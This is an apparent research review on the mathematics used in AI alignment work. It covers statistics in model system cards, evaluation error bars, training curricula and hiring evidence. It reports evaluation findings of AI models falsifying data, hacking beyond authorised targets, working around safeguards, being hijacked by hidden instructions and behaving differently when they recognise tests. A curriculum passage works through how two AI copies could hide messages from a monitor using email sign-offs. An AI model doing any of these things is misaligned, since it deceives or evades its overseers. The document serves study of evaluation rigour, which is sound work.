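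Two people should code the same items without seeing each other's answers. When a category is rare, the percentage of items they agree on would overstate how well they agree. Suppose each marks 20 of 400 papers as using logic, but only 10 of those papers are the same. They disagree about 20 papers and agree about the other 380, or 95%. But two coders who each marked 5% of papers at random would agree 90.5% of the time, since both would usually say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. Here it is (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. This fairly reflects that they agreed on only 10 of the 30 papers that either of them marked.

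Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is very common, so Silva and Oduro report Gwet's AC1 as well. Their two language models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper to keep it in the study, with a kappa of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.79. One of the two researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this misses papers that both models got wrong. A new study should also have someone check a random sample of the labels on which everyone agrees.

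*The margin of error.* With 400 items a year, the uncertainty from sampling alone would be:

| Share of papers using a field | Expected number in 400 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 20% | 80 | ±3.9 points |
| 5% | 20 | ±2.1 points |
| 1% | 4 | from 0.4% to 2.5% |

This is enough to detect large changes. If the share of papers that prove a theorem rose from 10% in one year to 20% in another, the study would almost certainly find a significant difference. It would detect a rise from 10% to 15% only a little more than half the time, so combining several years would be better for detecting small changes.

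A sample of 400 papers is too small for the rarest fields. If 1% of papers use logic, the sample would have about four of them, but could easily have two or seven by chance. For these fields, the researchers could search the complete list of papers for terms such as "Löb's theorem" or "functor", read every paper they find, and take a random sample only of the rest.

Reading up to 4,000 items at 20 minutes each would take about 1,300 hours, somewhat less than a year's work for one person, and the second coder would add to that. The nearest precedent in alignment, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), is much smaller. It scored 94 influential papers on their philosophical positions, entirely by hand. A language model could make the first pass and find the proofs, leaving people to judge what the mathematics is for.

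Weighing documents of very different sizes would be difficult whatever the budget. The Shallow Review notes that OpenAI's system cards, at about 60 pages each, now contain a large amount of the company's public safety work. A count of items would give each card the same weight as a short forum post. The study should therefore report laboratory documents separately and code them chapter by chapter.

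## Statistics in model evaluations and laboratory reports

Evaluations made up about a quarter of the outputs in the Shallow Review, and companies rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. The mathematics in these evaluations is mostly statistics. Many empirical researchers believe that their work needs only a little mathematics. If they are right, the statistics should support the conclusions that companies draw from the evaluations.

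### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the results are plain percentages. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some tests, including one of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It describes one drop in score as "not statistically significant". Some of the biology tests use correlations and standard measures of prediction error. A first course or two in statistics would cover all of these methods.

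The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, gives most results in words rather than numbers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's accuracy on factual questions was slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars", and that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It calls a test of political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

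Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, from November 2025, describes a different kind of uncertainty, which formulas for error bars cannot remove. It calls its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

OpenAI often publishes the counts behind its percentages, so readers can work out the missing intervals. These come from Wilson's formula, explained below, and treat every trial as independent:

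| Test | Astra | 95% interval | Comparison | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a test system | 10 of 22 | 27–65% | Sol: 1 of 22 | 1–22% |
| Falsified research data | 17 of 10,000 | 0.11–0.27% | Sol: 36 of 100 | 27–46% |
| Attacked outside targets when told not to use the internet | 2 of 500 | 0.1–1.4% | Astra, not told: 60 of 499 | 9–15% |
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 34 of 54,218 | 0.04–0.09% | Sol: 73 of 54,218 | 0.11–0.17% |

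Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the second test, and AISI ran the third. None of the four differences appears to be due to chance, which supports OpenAI's main comparisons. The sizes of the differences are less certain. OpenAI reports 53% fewer severe flags for Astra in the last test, but a standard interval for that reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

### The interval around a success rate

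Companies used to publish even fewer intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that researchers put the highest score in bold without testing whether the difference was significant. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from all the questions that someone might have asked. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error and the 95% interval are

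SE = √(p(1 − p)/n), and p ± 1.96 × SE.

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known correct scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the correct score only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, or none, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

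This problem is worse for safety evaluations than for most others, because failures are usually rare. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and researchers test it 100 times. There is a 37% chance that they see no failures, in which case the formula gives a "95%" interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. Wilson's interval contains every underlying rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. In the first section's example of 3 harmful answers to 200 prompts, the observed rate is 1.5%. If the underlying rate were 4%, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the observed rate would be only 1.8 standard errors away, so 4% stays in the interval. The ordinary formula excludes 4% because it calculates the standard error from the observed 1.5%, and it gives an impossible lower limit of −0.2%.

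When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores should be calculated by pairing their answers to each question. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 62. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the difference is 8 points, plus or minus 13. Now suppose both models get the same 60 questions right, the first gets 10 more that the second misses, and the second gets 2 that the first misses. With the answers paired, the difference is 8 points, plus or minus 6.6, an interval that excludes zero. Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it requires no more testing.

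### What zero failures can establish

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, a failure rate of 1% is still just about plausible, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

In Apollo's test, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Under the rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or 0.015%, which would mean 150 cases in a million similar tasks.

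In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in difficult hacking tasks, and Astra 0% of the time. Astra's true rate could still be above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. It could be as high as 6% if there were 50 trials, or 0.3% if there were 1,000. The difference from Sol is convincing either way, but a developer planning to run the model millions of times needs to know which limit applies. OpenAI warns in the system card that zero attacks in this test do not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in practice.

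A small failure rate can also matter more when someone is trying to cause the failure. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in outside material. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%.

### Why related questions widen the interval

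All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Many evaluations break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or many versions of one scenario. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong.

Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model. Accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled it, to 1.34 points.

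The size of the effect depends on how many questions share a source, m, and on the correlation ρ between the results of questions from the same source. The usual formula multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on school mathematics problems generated from templates, where versions of the same template might differ only in names and numbers. The correlation was about 0.74, so the formula gives 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 for 10 versions each of 10 templates. Those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score about half the time.

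The effect was much weaker for software tasks, where the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random increased the typical variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Researchers can correct for clustering after an evaluation only if its tasks come from enough sources. With 10 templates, Qiu's corrected intervals contained the right score 85% of the time. When all the tasks came from a single software project, the intervals never contained it, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu therefore recommends estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations.

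Apollo's 10,000 runs have the same limitation. All of them used one simulated research task, so the interval of 0.11–0.27% applies only to that task. Another 10,000 runs of the same task would narrow the interval but would not show whether Astra falsifies data in other kinds of work.

Some of OpenAI's own intervals may be too narrow for a related reason. In one test of deliberate underperformance, the model attempted each of 50 coding tasks three times. If OpenAI treated all 150 attempts as independent trials in Wilson's formula, and the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.5, the intervals should have been about 40% wider.

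### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a regression to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the test suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times.

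METR uses logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the log-odds of success on a three-hour task are 0.6 × log(12/3) = 0.83. The odds are e^0.83, or 2.3 to 1, so the probability of success is about 70%. It is 80% for tasks of about 1 hour 11 minutes.

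The estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on β when most tasks are much shorter than that horizon. If a different curve also gave 80% at 1 hour 11 minutes but had a β of 0.7, the 50% horizon would be 8.6 hours instead of 12.

METR made a mistake of this kind. Its software included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. People could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, so METR had already added longer ones in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. The suite still had none longer than 30 hours.

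Other reasonable choices affect the estimate at least as much. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, mainly because the model did so well on five public research tasks. If the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours despite the better performance, because fewer failures on easy tasks would make the fitted curve steeper.

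METR estimates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data and redoes the calculation each time. It samples whole families of tasks first to account for clustering. The intervals are very wide. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

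The post itself criticises the shape of the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR originally estimated the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Another commenter replied that many other curves fit the data and still show exponential progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* drops the assumption that tasks of equal length are equally hard. METR's analysis found that most reasonable alternatives stay within the published intervals, so the broad trend is much better supported than any one model's horizon.

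Trends fitted to other measures can be just as sensitive. According to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company estimated that progress on a capability index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Bowyer and colleagues write that benchmarks "rarely quantify" statistical uncertainty, and Miller made a similar complaint. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many evaluation papers report it. On the checklist in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), authors must state whether their main results have error bars, intervals or significance tests, and explain which sources of variation these include. A fairly easy way to start a survey would be to count the answers on many such checklists and then check a sample against the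 papers.

The second question on the checklist matters because an error bar can leave out most of the uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions and only five human testers. The best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small samples of questions and people, and for variation between runs, the researchers are 95% confident only that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher.

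Empirical work often uses less statistics than its conclusions require, though the missing methods are seldom advanced. The methods for handling clustering and rare failures go a little beyond the probability that Nanda and Smith recommend. A researcher could learn the main formulas in a few days, but recognising which trials are independent takes more experience.

### When the measure is wrong

Many evaluators would say that precision is a secondary problem. A confidence interval describes how much a score might change with another sample of similar questions, but it doesn't show whether the questions measure the right thing.

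In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 63% of 60 questions correctly (Wilson interval 51–74%), against an expert baseline of 80%. It refused many of the others. Counting refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows, raises the score to 90% (80–95%). Whether Astra reaches the expert baseline therefore depends mainly on whether refusals count as correct, and error bars on either score would not show this.

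A more serious problem arises when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in the others. If it recognises half of 10,000 test tasks, researchers will see about 10 failures. They would estimate a rate of 0.1%, with an interval of 0.05–0.18%, which excludes the 0.2% they wanted to measure, and running more tests would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

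Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the apparently good results may be warning signs. In the earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing a "this is a test" direction raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%, which shows how much awareness of testing could affect results.

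Better statistics can help with part of this problem. In the simulated coding work, Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks where neither model mentioned one, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, but the check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

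## Whether curricula match practice

People who want to run evaluations like these often join a training programme first. The 2026 programmes differ on mathematics nearly as much as the older reading lists did.

### What the programmes of 2026 teach

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London. Its ninth round was scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. An optional first week covers neural networks and how to train them. The other four weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a research project. No week is about mathematics. ARENA expects applicants to code well in Python and have "some knowledge" of linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants take a coding test but no mathematics test, and those admitted do about eight hours of preparation, including some linear algebra.

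ARENA received 571 applications for the previous round, in May and June, and 26 people finished. Twelve of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and participants' fields included epidemiology and particle physics. Many of them therefore probably knew far more mathematics than the course required.

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, promises "more math and less coding" than ARENA. The first Iliad Intensive ran for four weeks in April 2026, with one module a day for 20 days. It took 16 of 40 applicants, a far higher share than ARENA accepts, though later rounds may be more competitive. Iliad looks mainly for mathematical expertise, which usually means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The bar may be lower in practice, since Iliad told one person who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught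 themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough for admission in April.

Iliad announced further Intensives through to November, most of them four weeks long, and a research fellowship of about three months from 7 September. It selects participants for all of them by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad (2026) later added three more fellowships, of 11 to 14 weeks, because it expects advanced AI soon and wants to bring people into the field quickly.

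The published materials for the April Iliad course list deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science as prerequisites. The course's day on reinforcement learning shows how it differs from ARENA. Students can either follow the first day of ARENA's material, writing programs that learn to act in small grid worlds, or prove that such programs work.

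A simple example shows the difference between the coding version and the theory version. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step, and a point at the next step is worth 0.9 of a point now. The total value V of continuing forever is 1 point now plus 0.9 times the same value again, which gives the Bellman equation V = 1 + 0.9V, with solution V = 10. A program can find this answer by starting with a guess of 0 and repeatedly replacing the guess V with 1 + 0.9V. The next three guesses are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, with errors of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. A student on the coding version writes this loop and watches the guesses approach 10, while a student on the theory version proves that every step shrinks the error by a tenth, whatever the first guess. That result is a simple example of the fixed point theorems that Garrabrant recommends.

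Some of Iliad's subjects are not on any of the older lists. One module covers steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. It includes a proof that perfect hiding requires H(M) ≤ H(K), where H(M) is the information in the message, in bits, and H(K) is the information in a secret key that the sender and receiver share.

Suppose an AI system sends a copy of itself a hidden yes or no by ending an email with "regards" or "best wishes", which it normally uses equally often. The two copies share one secret coin flip, and "regards" means yes if the coin landed heads and no if it landed tails. A monitor who doesn't know the result sees each ending half the time, whatever the message, and learns nothing. If the system uses the same coin flip for a second email, two yeses always produce matching endings, and a yes and a no never do. The endings of ordinary emails would match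 half the time, so the monitor can detect the pattern unless the copies use a separate secret coin flip for each hidden bit.

MATS is a fellowship for mentored research and has no common syllabus. Applicants to its Autumn 2026 programme chose among seven tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity. The Theory track asks for "serious mathematical maturity" and gives proofs, probability, type theory and dynamical systems as examples of formal reasoning, but its mentors look for very different backgrounds. ARC wants a strong mathematics background, while the mentors of a stream on simplified models of deep learning want statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. A stream on how agents model one another has no required qualifications. Applicants to Abram Demski's stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, are rated roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

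Introductory courses require much less mathematics. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings, and its technical preparation is a self-paced introduction to neural networks. BlueDot Impact's courses are also a common first step.

University mathematicians have begun to teach the subject too. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto from September to December 2026, has no formal prerequisites and room for 60 students. It uses techniques from statistics and probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic. Yevgeny Liokumovich, who teaches it, suggests Iliad's curriculum as reading, so the two courses are not entirely independent evidence of which mathematics matters.

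### The lists compared with the record

In the table below, "yes" means a source teaches or recommends the subject in its own right. "Some" means the subject is optional, brief or part of another one, and "assumed" means students should know it before they start. A dash means the source includes little or none of the subject. The Nanda and Smith column includes what Nanda added in 2025. MATS has no column because each mentor sets different requirements.

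The last column is a judgement of how much researchers use each field. An asterisk marks a rating based on indirect evidence, mainly the topics of papers.

| Field | MIRI 2013 | MIRI 2015 | Wentworth | Nanda and Smith | ARENA | Iliad | Apparent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Assumed | High* |
| Calculus and optimisation | Some | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High* |
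| Probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Assumed | High* |
| Statistics | Some | Yes | Some | Some | – | Assumed | High in evaluations |
| Information theory | – | – | Yes | Some | – | Yes | Medium, mostly as notation* |
| Causal inference | – | – | Yes | – | Some | Some | Medium* |
| Game theory and economics | – | Some | Yes | – | – | Some | Medium* |
| Learning theory | Some | Some | – | – | – | Yes | Low to medium* |
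| Computability and complexity | Yes | Yes | Some | – | – | Yes | Low* |
| Control theory | – | – | Some | – | – | – | High in older safety engineering, low elsewhere* |
| Incompleteness and provability | Yes | Yes | Some | – | – | Some | Low* |
| Set theory and model theory | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Very low* |
| Category theory | Yes | Some | – | – | – | – | Low* |

Curricula match practice best in linear algebra, probability and optimisation. Researchers seem to use all three constantly, and every recent source teaches or expects them. The clearest mismatch in these subjects dates from 2015, when MIRI's guide made linear algebra optional.

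Logic and foundations made up 27% of MIRI's 2013 course list. Iliad recruits people much like those MIRI wanted, but it gives agent foundations one day in 20, and agent foundations work made up under 2% of the outputs in the Shallow Review. Courses, days and papers are different units, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Model theory seems to be recommended more than it is needed, even for agent foundations. Helm recommended it for the problem of self-improvement. Iliad now teaches that problem, along with Löb's theorem and logical induction, without listing model theory or set theory as prerequisites. The MATS Theory track doesn't single out either subject. A specialist might still need them for a new result, but a full course in either is hard to justify for most people entering the field.

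Metamathematics, the study of what formal systems can prove, includes Löb's theorem and the obstacles to trusting a successor. These ideas are essential to a few alignment papers, and the rest don't need them. The 2013 list probably included more metamathematics than anyone needed, but it was reasonable to include the subject.

Category theory is missing from all four of the newer columns. It is used mainly in a few programmes, including ARIA's, and someone who wants to join one will have to learn it elsewhere.

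The evidence that statistics is used in practice is more direct than for other fields, because public system cards contain intervals and significance claims. Yet ARENA does not list statistics among the published topics for its evaluations week, which are benchmarks, pipelines, agents, AI control and case studies. Iliad expects students to know statistics already and has no module on it. MIRI's 2015 guide, written for people who would prove theorems, includes statistics most clearly of all the lists in the table.

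An instructor may explain error bars while students build a benchmark, which a list of topics wouldn't show. ARENA's participants rated their competence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. But these self-ratings don't measure whether a participant could correctly widen a confidence interval when ten questions are about the same passage.

Curricula probably lack formal statistics more than experimental practice. ARENA's students replicate published results and spend a week on a project, which is arguably how most scientists learn to design experiments. But they may learn to choose a good baseline this way without learning how many trials they need.

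Game theory may be another subject that researchers use more than the programmes teach. Work on systems with many agents or many users made up 8% of the Shallow Review's outputs, though much of it is experimental. The Fields Institute course spends a week on cooperation, bargaining and collusion between AI agents. ARENA lists nothing similar, and Iliad covers game theory mainly through debate and through models of a person and an AI system working together.

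*Learning theory.* Iliad gives five of its 20 days to its cluster on learning, which includes singular learning theory. The Shallow Review's 14 outputs on how models change during training and 6 on Kosoy's agenda make up less than 3% of its total. On these figures, learning theory's share of the curriculum now exceeds its share of research by more than logic's does. But the figures overstate the gap, because part of the cluster covers other topics, such as tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and counts of safety papers miss much of the relevant learning theory.

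### What employers say they need

Employers seldom mention mathematics when asked what is missing. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said the field lacks senior people who can supervise others, so they want recruits who need little supervision. The technical gaps they named were in deeper machine learning training, navigating large codebases and writing code suited to how long it has to last. They also wanted "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

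The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten in all, most wanted people who could lead work independently. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running AI safety organisations suggested ways to prepare for a job. BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that several people mentioned, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Some of the organisations do policy work, so this order is weak evidence about preparation for technical research.

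These answers don't show that mathematics is unimportant, because people asked about gaps will name what is scarce, and mathematics may not be. If half the applicants for a job have doctorates in technical subjects, the employer has no reason to list linear algebra as a gap.

Job advertisements can't settle whether curricula match practice either. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) counts the skills attached to three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research appeared on 43% of them, software engineering on 21%, information security on 19% and data on 2%. The board has no label for mathematics, so a job for a complexity theorist would appear under research. It also lists only the main skills for each job and omits jobs that organisations fill privately.

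*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, warns that many of its sources are outdated or unreliable. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had specifically checked, but that the general picture still seemed right.

### What mentors chose

Selection data are more informative than interviews here because they show which applicants mentors preferred. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's applications, covers about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and about 120 offers. For the empirical track, language models scored applicants on research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Technical execution counted for 35% of the total score, and mathematics for a fifth of that, or 7% of the total.

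One part of the analysis, *Are the composite weights right?*, works out which weights would best have predicted whether at least one mentor ranked an applicant. Mentors ranked 65 of the 480 applicants in the data. Research skills get a weight of 57% and mathematics gets 23%, which is more than software engineering and machine-learning engineering together.

This suggests that mentors cared about mathematics more than the designers of the score expected, but the evidence is fairly weak. When a ranked applicant is compared with an unranked one, the ranked applicant scores higher 67% of the time under the original score (95% interval 60–74%) and 71% of the time under the fitted weights (64–78%). The two intervals overlap heavily.

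The 480 had also passed a cut based on the total score, which can distort the weights. An applicant with weak research skills could pass only by being strong at something else, perhaps engineering. Among those who passed, strong engineers would then tend to be weaker researchers, so engineering could seem not to matter to mentors even if they valued it. This may partly explain why machine-learning engineering gets a weight of zero.

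The preference for mathematics also seems to depend on the research area. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how a mathematics score one standard deviation higher changed the odds that a mentor in each area would rank an applicant, with the other scores held fixed:

- In interpretability, it multiplied the odds by about 3.2.
- In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, it multiplied them by 0.9.
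- In AI control and oversight, it multiplied them by about 1.2. (The write-up calls this effect strongly negative, but its own figures show a small positive one.)

The result for interpretability is surprising because Nanda and Smith tell newcomers to this area not to overestimate the skills they need. The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream, which has a separate selection process. Other mentors may work on more theoretical projects or treat mathematics as a sign of general ability. The estimate is also based on only 41 applicants ranked by mentors in this area.

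Mentors in evaluations, the area that relies most on statistics, showed no clear preference for applicants who were better at mathematics, which fits the gap in teaching. But a general mathematics score isn't a test of statistics, and an applicant who has proved theorems in topology may never have calculated a confidence interval.

It would be more useful to know whether mathematics makes fellows better researchers, but *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* could not test this. The three earlier cohorts it examined, with 55 to 67 fellows in each, had no separate mathematics score, and the summer 2026 fellows had no mentor ratings when the analysis appeared in May. In the earlier cohorts, what MATS knew about fellows when they applied explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation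 with those ratings. Mentors' apparent preference for mathematics may be an equally poor guide to performance.

The evidence from former fellows is also inconclusive. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV and 24 by giving them professional connections. The survey didn't separate mathematics from other skills. Answering was also voluntary, and alumni with good jobs in the field were probably more likely to respond.

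### Different lists for different jobs

Defenders of the older lists can reply that nobody wrote them for the average alignment researcher. Soares wanted people who could follow MIRI's active research, Nanda and Smith were preparing people for interpretability, and ARENA trains engineers. A course for theorists should keep provability even though most alignment papers measure language models.

This is largely right, and it explains most of the differences in the table. Someone who wants to work with Demski should study different things from someone who wants to build evaluations. There is also demand for theorists, since both the MATS Theory track and the Iliad Fellowship recruit them.

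A related defence is that low use doesn't prove low value. Researchers may rarely use a field because it doesn't help them or because few of them know it. Complexity theory had little to do with alignment until a few people who knew it proposed debate. A curriculum that taught only the mathematics in the average paper would never produce such people. But this argument supports every neglected field equally, from model theory to fluid dynamics, so it doesn't help a student choose among them.

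The reply also works less well for model theory and statistics. Even courses for theorists now leave out model theory, so including it on the 2013 list looks like a mistake about what theorists would need. And ARENA spends a week preparing people to run evaluations, work that ordinarily involves statistics.

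## How much mathematics to learn before starting research

Most alignment papers use a handful of undergraduate subjects, and it is tempting to conclude that newcomers should learn those subjects and then start work. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Newcomers should learn the mathematics that helps people do useful alignment research.
2. Published work shows which mathematics that is.
3. Most published work uses linear algebra, probability, statistics and optimisation.
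4. Time spent on other mathematics delays research.
5. So newcomers should learn those four subjects and begin.

Few people would dispute the aim. The description of published work relies on counts of topics, so it may be wrong in places, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Extra study delays research, although it can make up for the delay later. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that published work reliably shows what researchers need to know.

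### What published work leaves out

People publish what they can finish. A problem that nobody knows how to state precisely leads to few papers, however important it is.

Published methods also suit today's systems. When a chat model misbehaves in a test, researchers can look for the cause, retrain the model and test it again. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that this will not always be possible, and that for some parts of a smarter-than-human system, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. If that is right, papers about current models are a poor sample of the work that will matter most. But the essay also warns that a science of AI would probably make AI systems more powerful long before it solved alignment, so even someone who accepts the need for theory might hesitate to develop it.

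In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) thinks it is too early to conclude that there isn't enough time left for mathematical safety work, and argues that foundational research is also useful for aligning current kinds of system. A participant in the forum discussion *Why theorems* hopes that theorems about what training selects for will help people design training environments that select for safe behaviour.

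Theory may also go unused because it doesn't help. One commenter on *Does anyone's full-time job include reading and understanding all the most-promising formal alignment work* thinks the search for formal proofs of safety has failed and is probably hopeless. The commenter also thinks that adding mathematics to ideas from psychology or machine learning confuses people more often than it helps them understand.

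A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum discussion from 2026, gives a better reason for doubt. Programs are so varied that people can prove very little about them in general, and computability theorists make progress only where there is extra structure. This affects agent foundations, which has involved proofs about programs from the beginning. Other problems in the field are ill-defined. For example, researchers want a theory of what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so they first have to use philosophical argument to decide what properties the theory should have. A working mathematician in the discussion had the same impression.

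Both explanations are probably right about some fields. A reasonable test of a theory is whether it has predicted something about trained networks that people then checked. Singular learning theory passed this test on a small scale when it helped Wang and Murfet choose which bracket rule a model would learn, and Simplex's theory predicted a fractal that its researchers then found. Set theory and model theory have no comparable success. So while the possible need for a new theory is a good reason for some people to specialise in theory, it is a weak reason for every newcomer to study its foundations.

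### A broad base or a small problem

A newcomer who knows which subjects matter still has to decide when to learn them. The forum discussion *Build knowledge base first or backchain* compares building a broad base first with starting from a problem and working backwards to whatever it requires, which the participants call backchaining.

CharlesRW, who favours learning the mathematical base first, accepts that starting with a problem saves time and gives direct experience of research. But someone who learns a tool only through one unusual application may misunderstand it and miss other uses for it. Learning a subject in order also gives a sense of how a field advances.

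Another participant, who had spent about a year preparing for alignment research, recommends learning the obvious prerequisites and then everything else "lazily, as it comes up". The participant thinks it is important to reach the point of posing and solving small problems, because this gives the student feedback, and that Wentworth's guide requires too much study before the student works on alignment itself. For example, someone who wants an AI agent to be suitably cautious must first decide what caution means, and textbooks on dynamical systems or economics don't teach that. The participant recommends doing half a PhD, or working with someone experienced, before attempting conceptual research.

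The two plans have similar prerequisites. CharlesRW would study linear algebra and probability properly and look up much of the rest when needed, while the other participant would require linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms. They mainly disagree about what to do next.

The recommendations require very different amounts of study time. The career guide for research engineers allows 100 to 200 hours for mathematics and introductory machine learning together, or up to five weeks of full-time study. If a university course takes 150 hours, Helm's 22 courses would take 3,300 hours, or about 19 months full-time.

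How much this matters depends on how long the student expects to have. Suppose one student starts research after one month and another after 19, and both must stop at the same deadline, perhaps because AI systems have taken over the work. To accomplish as much, the second student would have to be more productive by these factors:

| Time until the deadline | Research after 1 month of study | Research after 19 months of study | Productivity needed |
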